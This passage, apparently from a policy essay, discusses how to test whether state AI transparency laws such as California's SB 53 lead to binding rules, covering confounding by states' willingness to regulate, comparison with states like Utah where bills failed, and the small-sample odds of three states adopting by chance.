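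Comparing states could show the effect of the laws as a whole, including effects that legislators never mention. But states that passed transparency laws were already more willing to regulate. California's legislature had approved SB 1047 before it considered SB 53, so California might adopt binding rules sooner than Texas even if SB 53 had no effect. A fairer test would compare the three adopting states with states where similar bills narrowly failed for reasons unrelated to local opinion. Utah may be one such state, since its bill passed a House committee without dissent before the White House intervened.

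Three states are also a very small sample. If each state had a 25% chance (an invented figure) of adopting binding rules by 2030, with or without a transparency law, at least two of the three would adopt them about 16% of the time by chance. All three would do so less than 2% of the time, so that result would be more persuasive evidence that transparency laws made a difference, unless an AI disaster or a national campaign had pushed all three states in the same direction. The comparison would be stronger if more states passed transparency laws, but a federal ceiling on state rules would end it.
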